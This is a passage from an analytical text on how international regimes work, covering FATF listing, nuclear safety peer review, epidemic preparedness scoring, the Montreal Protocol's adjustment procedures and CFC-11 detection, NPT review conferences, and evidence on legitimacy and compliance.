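The evidence on terrorism is mixed. Ferencsik's *Mission Accomplished?* compares 138 countries and finds no significant relationship between following the FATF's recommendations and the number of terrorist attacks or their cost. Morse reports that attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but adds that worried governments may be taking other measures at the same time. The law's effect could also be understated, because a country that expects more attacks has more reason to tighten its laws. Many attacks cost very little to carry out, and even the attacks of 11 September, which were unusually expensive, cost only $300,000 to $500,000.

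There are no good figures for money laundering itself. Researchers lack both AP (what actually happened) and NR (the result without the regime) in the Oslo-Potsdam formula. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their findings concern pressure on the formal financial system and do not show that laundering fell. The FATF has clearly changed the law in many countries, but nobody knows whether it has reduced money laundering.

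### Who pays, and what defenders reply

Listing mostly hurts poorer countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three members of the Global North on the lists: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Two of the three have since been removed. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that the banking rules large economies adopted after the 2008 financial crisis had a related side effect, reducing trade finance in weaker economies, where exports also fell.

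Charities have suffered too. Banks have delayed or refused transfers to aid groups in places such as Syria and Somalia, where a small payment can require expensive checks. The FATF once described non-profit organisations in its standards as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, and some governments used the standards to justify restricting groups they disliked.

Defenders reply that the FATF never told banks to abandon whole countries. It has urged them to judge each client's risk, and in 2016 it stopped describing charities as particularly vulnerable. Correspondent banks also withdrew for other reasons, including new capital requirements. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial systems, and it will normally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk. Its current evaluations also give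 more weight to results. As for the emphasis on laws, Morse points out that extradition becomes harder when a suspect's conduct isn't a crime in the country where they live.

The new criteria could spare some of the poorest countries. Advice to banks seems less likely to work, because a bank that keeps a small, risky client still earns little from it and pays the whole fine if something goes wrong.

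### Nuclear safety reviews without penalties

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, uses peer review but has no ratings or penalties. Every three years, each party writes a report on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants. Other parties send written questions, and groups of countries then discuss the reports in Vienna and note problems for each government to address before the next meeting. Most governments publish their reports, but the discussions are confidential because engineers may admit weaknesses to one another that they would not admit publicly.

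Japan shows the limits of this approach. The convention requires governments to separate nuclear regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, yet from 2001 Japan's main nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted the industry. That arrangement remained in place after review meetings in 2002, 2005 and 2008. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster.

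Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria had also joined the convention, but they closed their oldest Soviet-designed reactors because the European Union made closure a condition of membership and helped to pay for it. These cases suggest that peer review is weak when the remedy would require a government to close a power station or a ministry to give up influence. The reviews may still have helped engineers adopt many small improvements from one another that went unreported.

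Private ratings can also have consequences. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects their plants and rates them privately. The companies' own insurer considers these ratings when it sets premiums.

### Scoring readiness for epidemics

Health is one of the few fields in which governments and outsiders have scored the same abilities. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, every state rates itself each year on areas such as laboratories and outbreak detection. Since 2016, governments have also been able to invite foreign experts to score them from 1 to 5 in a Joint External Evaluation. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics routinely challenge the self-assessments as unreliable and easy to manipulate, and that use of the external evaluation remains limited.

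Where countries have both self-assessed and external scores, governments have generally scored themselves higher than the external evaluators did. The gap does not measure dishonesty, because the two questionnaires differ and years may separate the answers. Countries volunteer for external evaluation, so the worst prepared may not take part. The visiting experts also start from the government's own assessment and agree the scores with its officials, which probably narrows the gap. A poor country may welcome a low score because it can show the result to donors.

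Outside ratings can also be wrong. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which American researchers compile, ranked the United States first for preparedness. The country then had one of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich nations. The index was better at measuring laboratories and plans than at predicting how politicians and the public would behave.

Governments have resisted stronger checks. The World Health Organization is testing a system in which states review one another's preparedness, but this too is voluntary. According to Deol and colleagues, negotiators replaced the word "compliance" with "monitoring implementation" in the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. The agreement requires only periodic reports and leaves any further mechanism to later meetings.

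### When information is enough

Information can change what a government does if the government had misjudged its own interests. Suppose that repairing a fault costs 10 and would save the government 12, but officials believe it would save only 6. A good report or a visiting engineer can correct the mistake without any threat. If the true saving is 4, the same report changes nothing unless somebody can make inaction cost the government more than 6 extra. Lessons about valves and backup generators often show that a repair is worth making, but information alone is unlikely to persuade a ministry to give up control of its regulator, because the ministry would lose more than it gained.

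The audience also has to be able to see what it is punishing. A bank can easily check whether a country is on a list, and assessors can easily check whether it has passed a law, but neither can easily see how much dirty money passes through its property market. Pressure from banks has therefore worked best at getting countries to pass laws.

Punishment can also make self-reporting worse. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects such treatment has a reason to report its next outbreak late. Penalties are safer when they result from an outside assessment or a refusal to report, so that a government does not make itself worse off by admitting a problem early.

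## Regular review and revision of the rules

When inspectors or reviewers find that a rule is too weak, somebody has to change it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have tightened their rules many times. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and by 2026 they had phased out 99.5 percent of all such substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The NPT's members have held eleven review conferences since 1975 but have never amended the treaty.

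### What the first agreement limited

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments adopted a first treaty in Vienna in March 1985. It provided for research and data exchange but required no cuts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

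The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required richer countries to cut their consumption of five CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. It measures consumption indirectly:

$$\text{consumption} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}$$

Each chemical counts in proportion to the ozone that a tonne of it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11, used to make foam, counts as 1, and a tonne of the solvent CFC-113 counts as 0.8. A country that used 100 tonnes of each would start at 180. After halving that total, it could use 90 tonnes of CFC-11 and no CFC-113, or any other mix with a weighted total of 90. This let each country give up its easiest uses first.

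### Adjustments and amendments

Three panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, report to the parties at least every four years. Hundreds of experts contribute to the science report, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The 2026 timetable on that page set outside review of the drafts for April and a summary for the Ozone Secretariat for September, so that governments would have the summary before they met in November.

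A party that thinks the controls are too weak can propose an adjustment, which changes the limits or deadlines for a chemical the treaty already covers. The Secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, according to the treaty text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. Since the 1990s, that majority must also include most of the developing countries and most of the richer countries that vote. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

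No single government could block an adjustment. If all 198 parties voted, it would take 67 of them, or about 25 of the roughly 50 richer countries.

A 1995 change shows how simple an adjustment can be. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces the words "three point one" with "two point eight", which were percentages of a country's 1989 CFC consumption. The percentage helped set the country's allowance of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-depleting gases that had replaced many CFCs. For a country that had consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs, the change cut the allowance by 300 tonnes. The parties agreed on it on 7 December 1995, and it applied to all of them from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

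To add a new chemical or institution, the parties to the Montreal Protocol need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In London in June 1990, they adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), but the amendment did not enter into force until August 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 173 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by July 2026, almost ten years after it was adopted.

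The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, never by vote. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise. But the parties would also have reached consensus if they simply agreed with the adjustments.

The 1987 text also made stricter limits the default. The cut to 50 percent would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it. The rule that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 worked similarly.

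### From half to almost nothing

| Year and place | Procedure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Original treaty | Richer countries to halve five CFCs and freeze three halons (gases used to put out fires) |
| 1990, London | Adjustment | Richer countries to end those CFCs by 2000 |
| 1990, London | Amendment | Ten more CFCs and two solvents added; Multilateral Fund created |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Adjustment | End of CFCs in richer countries brought forward to 1996 |
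| 1992, Copenhagen | Amendment | HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide added |
| 2007, Montreal | Adjustment | Developing countries to end almost all HCFC use by 2030 instead of 2040 |
| 2016, Kigali | Amendment | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) added; richer countries to cut them by 85 percent by 2036 |

Two adjustments therefore turned a partial limit on the original CFCs into a ban without another round of ratification. The main replacements for HCFCs were HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment deals with this problem, which the protocol helped create, and gives most developing countries until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 percent.

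### Trade limits, money and exceptions

From 1990 the parties banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and they later restricted imports of some products containing those chemicals. Suppose a country earns 10 from exporting refrigerators, and joining the protocol would cost it 5. If members buy 20 percent of those exports, staying out costs it 2 in lost sales, so it stays out. If they buy 80 percent, staying out costs it 8, so it joins. Each new member makes it more expensive for the next country to stay out.

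The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat largely explains why every country joined. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992. The parties have used the same tactic to encourage states to ratify amendments. In 1997, for example, they banned trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the Copenhagen Amendment. The threat's effect is hard to measure, because countries joined before the parties had to carry it out on a large scale.

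Poorer countries also got more time and money. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the original chemicals per person could wait ten years before the controls applied, and they had until 2010 to end CFC use. The Multilateral Fund pays their extra costs. If converting a factory costs $3 million and saves it $1 million in running costs, the fund should pay about $2 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to create the fund. Seven developing and seven richer countries run the fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026).

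Expert advice has had less influence on the fund's budget. For 2027 to 2029, the technology panel first estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, between 40 and 54 percent of the estimate, and only $360 million of that was new money. For the previous three years they had approved almost $1 billion, the largest sum in the fund's history.

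A country can also request an exemption for an essential use that has no practical alternative, such as asthma inhalers that contained CFCs. Richer countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of what it had used in 1991, largely for strawberries and other crops. These exemptions shrank as farmers found alternatives, and they ended after 2016. Airlines still rely on one halon to put out fires on aircraft.

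An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each region, handles failures to comply. Governments may report their own difficulties, as Russia did in 1995 when it expected to miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The parties agreed on a new timetable, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and tied foreign aid to its progress. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. Both the management school and the enforcement school can cite this case, the first because of the aid and the second because of the export limits.

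### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, apart from small exempt uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012.

Scientists worked this out from the concentration of CFC-11 in the air. In rounded figures, the atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes, and natural processes destroy about one part in 52 each year, or 106,000 tonnes. If old foam and refrigerators leaked 55,000 tonnes a year, the total should have fallen by 51,000 tonnes a year. If it fell by only 38,000, somebody must have been emitting another 13,000. Part of the slowdown came from changes in the movement of air, which the scientists had to estimate and subtract.

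In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the researchers used computer models of the wind to locate the source. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

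Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers, several of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than legal alternatives. China inspected factories and shut down illegal production, though it reported finding far less than the measurements implied. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted the owner of a foam company that had used the gas. Global emissions fell by about 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. More than half of the fall probably occurred in eastern China.

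The parties never formally found China in breach. China acted after publicity and scientific evidence, without a trade penalty. But the evidence came from stations that scientists had set up for research, and they were near the source partly by luck.

A similar discrepancy remains unexplained for HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the HCFCs. Measurements imply that emissions are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year higher than governments and industry data can explain, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Under the Kigali Amendment, each tonne counts as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gap equals 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in the Global South, where coverage is poor.

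The rules also exempt chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5 percent of this "feedstock" escaped and that use would decline. A study in *Nature Communications*, reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes. For every 100 tonnes used in 2000, these figures imply emissions of about 9.5 tonnes in 2024, compared with the half a tonne or less that negotiators would have expected. The study estimates that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The parties discussed feedstocks in 2025 but postponed a decision.

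### Would CFCs have disappeared anyway?

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had already cut emissions in the late 1980s by more than the protocol required. The United States had an especially strong motive to make cuts. Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by its Environmental Protection Agency that the original cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the estimated benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. If these figures are even roughly right, the United States would have gained from making the cuts alone, so it had no reason to cheat.

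Producers also had something to gain. DuPont, the largest, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It could hope to sell more profitable substitutes to customers who no longer had a cheaper choice. Some users saved money too. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million eliminating CFC-113 from its electronics factories and saved about $4 million.

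Still, cheap substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont cut back its research on alternatives around 1981, when new controls seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986. Its managers said that substitutes were possible but would cost more, so there would be no market for them without limits on CFCs. Northern Telecom also discovered its savings only after it started looking for a way to comply. The political scientist Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panels sped up such discoveries, because the industry experts on them learned from one another which uses they could eliminate. However, such experts may favour their own companies' products.

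The CFC-11 episode is further evidence that substitutes alone did not solve the problem. Thirty years after the treaty, some foam makers still preferred the banned gas because it was cheaper. Without controls, many more firms in fast-growing economies would probably have made the same choice. The treaty therefore seems to have mattered less for the United States than for China and India, which might otherwise have expanded production for years.

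Simulations show how much damage that could have done. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modelled what would happen if production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year, which would multiply it tenfold between 1987 and 2065. In the model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a briefing from an environmental advocacy institute, says that the phase-out is preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. But in Newman's model nobody ever acts to limit the chemicals. Governments would surely have responded long before 2065, so the model gives an upper bound on the treaty's effect rather than a realistic picture of what would have happened without it.

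The Oslo-Potsdam formula is not very useful here, because production is already close to the optimum of zero. Suppose the world produces 5 units and would have produced 1,000 without the treaty. The effectiveness score is then 0.995. If it would have produced only 100, the score is still 0.95, although the treaty would have prevented only about a tenth as much production. For a nearly complete phase-out, the number of units prevented is more informative, but it depends entirely on how much would have been produced without the treaty.

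### The state of the ozone layer

Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). In the 2022 scientific assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment was due at the end of the year.

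Weather can hide this progress. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres, because strong winds around Antarctica trapped unusually cold air. It could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, according to NOAA (2026). Governments that judged the protocol by a single year might have concluded that it was failing, which is one reason to have scientists review the long-term trend.

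### The NPT's review conferences

The NPT's members meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. They decide by consensus, so one government can block the outcome. Conferences agreed on a full final document in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected wording on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

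Diplomats from 130 states tried again to reach agreement in New York in April and May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that after four weeks they failed to agree on an eight-page draft. The conference president had produced four versions. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a paragraph about Iran's breach of its obligations. The United States insisted on referring to Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Other accounts emphasise the older dispute over disarmament, which might have prevented agreement even without the dispute over Iran.

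The members also failed to agree on strengthening the review process, because Russia, China and Iran blocked the decision. The Netherlands and other states proposed holding the next conference in 2030 but had not secured the necessary consensus, according to Elbahtimy (2026) in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

The NPT stays in force when a review conference fails, and IAEA inspections do not depend on the outcome. Even a successful conference does not change the treaty's obligations, because its final document contains political commitments. A majority of members must approve any amendment to the treaty, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board, and the amendment then binds only the states that ratify it. This helps explain why the main improvement in nuclear inspection, the Additional Protocol, came through the IAEA rather than a treaty amendment.

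### When review changes the rules

The NPT's members once made a binding decision at a review conference. The treaty originally ran for 25 years and allowed a simple majority to extend it. In 1995 more than 100 states backed a proposal to extend it indefinitely, and opponents let it pass without a vote because they would have lost. The same conference failed to agree on a final document, which required consensus. This is unusually good evidence that the voting rule matters, because both decisions involved the same treaty and the same governments in the same month. It is not conclusive, since extending an existing treaty is easier than agreeing on new obligations.

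ICAO's Council can likewise adopt standards by a two-thirds vote, and the OPCW's members voted to let inspectors name attackers. A vote achieves less if outvoted members can exempt themselves. The International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling in 1982, but its rules let members opt out by objecting, and Norway still hunts whales under its objection. A party to the Montreal Protocol, however, can opt out of an adjustment only by leaving the protocol, which would expose it to the trade limits.

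The power to change rules by vote is of little use if nobody knows the rules are failing. National reports showed almost no production of CFC-11 while emissions were rising, and only independent measurements revealed the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither independent evidence nor a way to overcome a veto. The NPT has independent evidence from the IAEA, but its review conferences cannot turn that evidence into new obligations and need every member's consent even to issue a statement.

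The ozone regime has independent scientists, a mandate to tighten controls and a voting rule that gives no single party a veto, yet its parties still put off decisions on feedstocks and monitoring stations. Governments value consensus and seem reluctant to outvote one another, especially when new rules would cost money or reveal more about their industries. Young also cautions that some of the regime's most notable features would not work for climate change.

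The voting rules have a selection problem too. Governments may have accepted binding majority decisions on CFCs because they expected the decisions to be affordable. Few nuclear powers would let other states vote on the size of their arsenals, and one that lost such a vote could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Adopting the ozone regime's voting rule would therefore probably drive the states whose weapons matter most out of the NPT, if they ever agreed to the rule.

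Even the ozone regime's fast procedure normally takes at least a year, with six months' notice before the meeting and another six months before the decision takes effect. That delay matters little for a gas that stays in the air for about 50 years, but much more for a technology such as AI that can change greatly within months.

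## Legitimacy and the terms of the bargain

If the parties to the Montreal Protocol ever adopted a limit by a divided vote, the governments that lost would have to apply a limit they had opposed. They might comply only to avoid trade restrictions, or they might comply because they thought the vote was a fair way to decide. In the second case, the regime would have legitimacy. Many writers count legitimacy among the reasons regimes succeed, but it is harder to observe than a report or an inspection, and a regime may gain it only after it has succeeded.

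### Two meanings of the word

Philosophers use legitimacy as a moral standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies one version, in which a body governs legitimately if it can justify its decisions with reasons that the people bound by those decisions could reasonably accept. Political scientists more often use the word to describe what people believe. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, define it as the belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately.

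Governments can accept a regime even if it is morally unjustified. The NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, has long argued that the treaty unfairly divides countries into those that may keep nuclear weapons and those that may not. Most other governments joined anyway. A regime's effectiveness depends more directly on whether people believe it is legitimate than on whether it is, because even a sound moral objection has no effect on the regime unless people are persuaded by it.

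People may accept an organisation because of how it works, for example because it makes decisions openly, uses expertise or gives its members an equal say. They may also accept it because of its results, if it solves problems or spreads the benefits fairly.

### How acceptance could replace some enforcement

*How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk 2024) draws on social psychology for three reasons why fair procedures might lead to compliance. People who had a say in a decision feel partly responsible for it. They take fair treatment as a sign that the group respects them as equals. And when they cannot judge a decision's likely results, they use the fairness of the procedure to judge whether they can trust the decision-maker. These findings are about individuals, so they apply to a state only through its ministers, officials, judges and voters.

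The tariff model of Downs and colleagues shows how much this might help. Suppose a state gains 2.5 periods of treaty benefits by cheating. It loses only 1.85 from a two-period punishment, so a third period is needed, which raises the loss to 2.71. But if enough people in that state think the treaty is fair, breaking it might also cause political damage at home, equivalent to, say, 1 period of benefits. Two periods of punishment would then be enough. In a very deep treaty, where cheating is worth 25 periods, even permanent punishment takes away only 19, and adding 1 would still leave the loss smaller than the gain. Legitimacy with an effect this small could therefore reduce the enforcement needed, but it could not sustain a treaty that states have very strong reasons to break.

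### What survey experiments found

Dellmuth and colleagues tested the sources of legitimacy on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Most participants read one sentence praising an international organisation, such as that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public". They then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading anything. The average rises in confidence, compared with the control group, were:

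| Quality | In how the organisation works | In what it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open decisions: 0.43 | Supports democracy within countries: 0.53 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decisions: 0.46 | Solves problems: 0.37 |
| Fair | Equal say for members: 0.26 | Equal share of benefits: 0.38 |

All six qualities raised confidence, so both procedure and results seem to matter. But because the control group read nothing, part of each rise could come from reading any good news. The effects also varied by subject. None of the six had a clear effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change. On military conflict, only the two democratic qualities had one, and an equal say for all members did not.

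Organisations have limited control over such beliefs. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, ran an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups affected opinions of international organisations more than the organisations' own messages did. This complicates the idea that public opinion makes governments comply, since a government that wants to break a rule can first persuade its voters that the rule is unfair.

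In 2021, Tokhi and colleagues invited some 12,000 staff of 35 international organisations to take a survey, and 978 completed its experiment. Each read a description of an imaginary organisation and judged how far its members would comply. On a scale from −2 to 2, expected compliance was 0.17 higher if the organisation could impose economic sanctions than if it could only name and shame. It was 0.15 higher if all members could take part in decisions than if a few powerful states dominated them. Using inspections as well as self-reports added 0.08, and bringing in outside experts added 0.06, but both effects could be due to chance.

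The difference between 0.17 and 0.08 could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that sanctions or fairness work better than inspection. The result on fairness also weakens when the analysis leaves out people who answered "don't know". Most importantly, the survey records what officials expect of an organisation that does not exist.

### Does legitimacy change what states do?

There is much less evidence about actual behavior. Young concludes that fairness matters most where a regime needs its members to keep taking part. International enforcement is weak, so it is hard to get a government to keep reporting its catches or funding a clean-up under rules it considers unfair. This conclusion is plausible, but it is a judgment drawn from many case studies, with no estimate of the size of the effect.

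The 2006 study of the International Regimes Database treated legitimacy as one of several influences on compliance. According to Breitmeier and colleagues, it found good compliance where suitable incentives were combined with legal procedures, a role for campaign groups in making the rules, and compliance arrangements that adapted over time. The incentives alone could explain much of that result. Breitmeier (2008), a book on the legitimacy of regimes, used the same database, so it is not independent evidence.

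In one comparison in the database, compliance was slightly lower in regimes that require unanimity than in those with majority voting, with an average partial correlation of 0.17 in favour of voting. This goes against a simple version of the theory, in which governments comply because they consented to each decision. The difference is too weak to show that majority voting improves compliance.

*Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when international organisations lose legitimacy. The researchers used news agency reports to find peaks of public criticism of 32 organisations between 1985 and 2020, then tracked their budgets, staff, formal powers and decisions. Some crises were followed by smaller budgets or fewer decisions, especially when governments and protesters criticised an organisation together, while others were followed by an increase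 in its formal powers. The researchers suggest that a crisis can also prompt an organisation's supporters to repair it. They did not measure whether states obeyed the rules, and organisations may attract more protest because they are already powerful.

None of this research shows that legitimacy makes states behave differently. Success may also produce legitimacy, since people in the 2016 experiment had more confidence in organisations that solved problems. A regime that succeeds for other reasons could become popular, so legitimacy and compliance could occur together even if legitimacy did not cause the compliance. A better test would be a regime that gave its weaker members more say without changing anything else. The ozone regime gave developing countries half the seats on the committee that runs its fund, but it also gave them money, so the effect of the seats is hard to isolate.

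### The NPT's unequal bargain

The NPT is a hard case for the claim that regimes need legitimacy, because it is unequal by design. Non-nuclear states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promise to pursue negotiations towards disarmament. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, holds that the treaty's legitimacy rests largely on this exchange.

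In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) draws on research by Dane Swango and Matthew Harries to argue that neither promise in the exchange was very firm, even at the start. The treaty let members continue civil nuclear cooperation with countries that had not signed. The United States was wary of giving members extra help, or of cutting off important holdouts such as Brazil. In 2008 the main supplier countries went further and exempted India from their usual restrictions on nuclear trade, although India had never joined the NPT.

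The disarmament promise in Article VI commits the parties to pursue negotiations but not to conclude them, and it sets no steps or dates. According to Harries, enough non-nuclear states valued the treaty's security benefits too much to hold out for a stronger commitment. The wording helped them accept second-class status, and the review conferences gave them a forum in which to keep arguing for disarmament.

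Cameron describes the treaty as partly an effort by Washington and Moscow to preserve their dominance, since a nuclear-armed country could more easily resist pressure from either of them. Even their allies were suspicious. West Germany ratified only in 1975, and France and China, both nuclear powers, stayed out until 1992.

The five nuclear-weapon states can point to a cut in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now. Their critics reply that the cuts came from the end of the Cold War, that all five states are modernising their weapons, and that no treaty has limited American or Russian forces since New START expired. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding.

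Frustration over disarmament led many governments to write a treaty of their own. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or hosting these weapons. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO country has joined.

### Why the NPT has lasted anyway

The NPT's membership has grown despite the treaty's unfairness, which suggests that unfairness alone does not destroy a regime. Scheinman (2021) recounts that South Africa dismantled its secret nuclear weapons and joined in 1991, and that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had returned the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union and joined by 1995. Brazil and Argentina gave up their presumed weapons programmes after civilian governments replaced military ones, and both later joined. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal,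 and no state has left in order to join the ban treaty.

These decisions show that a state can dislike the treaty's terms and still prefer them to a world in which its neighbours have nuclear weapons. They do not show that the new members thought the treaty was fair, and they had other causes, including the end of apartheid and American and Russian pressure on Ukraine.

Statistical evidence also suggests that disarmament has little influence on who seeks nuclear weapons. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, uses data on the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 to argue that American nuclear policy explains little once other security, economic and political factors are taken into account. *Minimum Deterrence Nonproliferation and Arms Reductions*, a critique of proposals for a much smaller American arsenal, likewise finds no evidence that shrinking it would discourage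 other countries from seeking weapons.

However, the size of the arsenal may be the wrong measure. A country that cuts from 20,000 warheads to 5,000 but plans to keep the rest forever has not obviously moved towards disarmament, and other governments may care more about its plans than about how many warheads it has.

Resentment may also affect decisions other than whether to build a bomb. Most non-nuclear states have no weapons programme, so their main promise is easy to keep. Stronger inspection needs their active consent, and Young's finding suggests that fairness should matter more there. Brazil has said it will not accept further restrictions without progress on disarmament, and it has not adopted the Additional Protocol. Egypt has refused the protocol while Israel remains outside the NPT. Both may have other reasons (Brazil has enrichment technology and a naval reactor project to protect).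 Still, the complaint of unfairness gives a government a respectable reason to refuse, one that the protocol's supporters cannot easily answer.

### Wide membership or demanding rules

The NPT's wording on disarmament is vague, which helped attract nearly every country, including the five nuclear-weapon states. The ban treaty prohibits nuclear weapons completely, and none of the countries that have them joined. Although the ban is far more demanding on paper, it has little depth in Downs and colleagues' sense, because most of its members had no nuclear weapons and no plans to acquire any. Its supporters hope that it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable everywhere. It is too early to rule that out, but the stigma against chemical weapons developed alongside a treaty that the largest owners of those weapons joined.

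Young argues that regimes usually need the widest possible coalition. In a national parliament, a party can pass a law with a bare majority because the law also binds those who opposed it. A treaty does not bind states that stay out, and they can benefit from it without taking on its obligations. The leading states therefore have a reason to make membership attractive to as many others as possible.

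Concessions can also weaken the rules, as with the Mediterranean Action Plan. Suppose 100 states each emit 10 units of a pollutant. A treaty that all of them will sign cuts 1 unit each, or 100 in total. A stricter treaty that only 15 will sign cuts 6 each, or 90 in total, and polluting industries may move to the other 85 states. If ten more states later accept the strict rules, the total cut rises to 150. So starting with strict rules and few states is better only if other states later adopt the rules, or if the first few states cause most of the problem.

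### Rules that spread from a small group

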